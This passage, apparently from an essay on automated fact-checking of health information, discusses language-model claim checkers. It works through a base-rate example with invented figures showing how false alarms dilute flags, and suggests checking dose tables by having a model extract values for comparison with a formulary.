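The experiments above suggest that such a checker should examine one claim at a time, without the publisher's name or seal. All six models in *Trust, but Don't Verify* were much better at finding bad statistics that way. But those tests did not focus on health, so they don't give an error rate for medical claims. Spotting an impossible number is also easier than noticing a missing warning, which was by far the most common fault on the herbal sites that Walji and colleagues reviewed.

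Even an accurate checker would raise many false alarms if most claims are correct. Suppose that 1% of claims are wrong, and that the checker flags 90% of the wrong claims and 2% of the correct ones (all three figures are invented). Of 10,000 claims, it would flag 90 wrong ones and 198 correct ones, so only 31% of its flags would be right. A search engine that automatically demoted every flagged page would penalize many accurate publishers.

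But a clinician would have only 288 claims to review instead of 10,000. That would remove most of the work, which was the main obstacle to certifying facts, though the checker would miss ten errors. For a dose table, the checker could be even simpler. A model would only have to copy out the doses and body weights, and an ordinary program could compare them with a formulary and flag a dose ten times too high.
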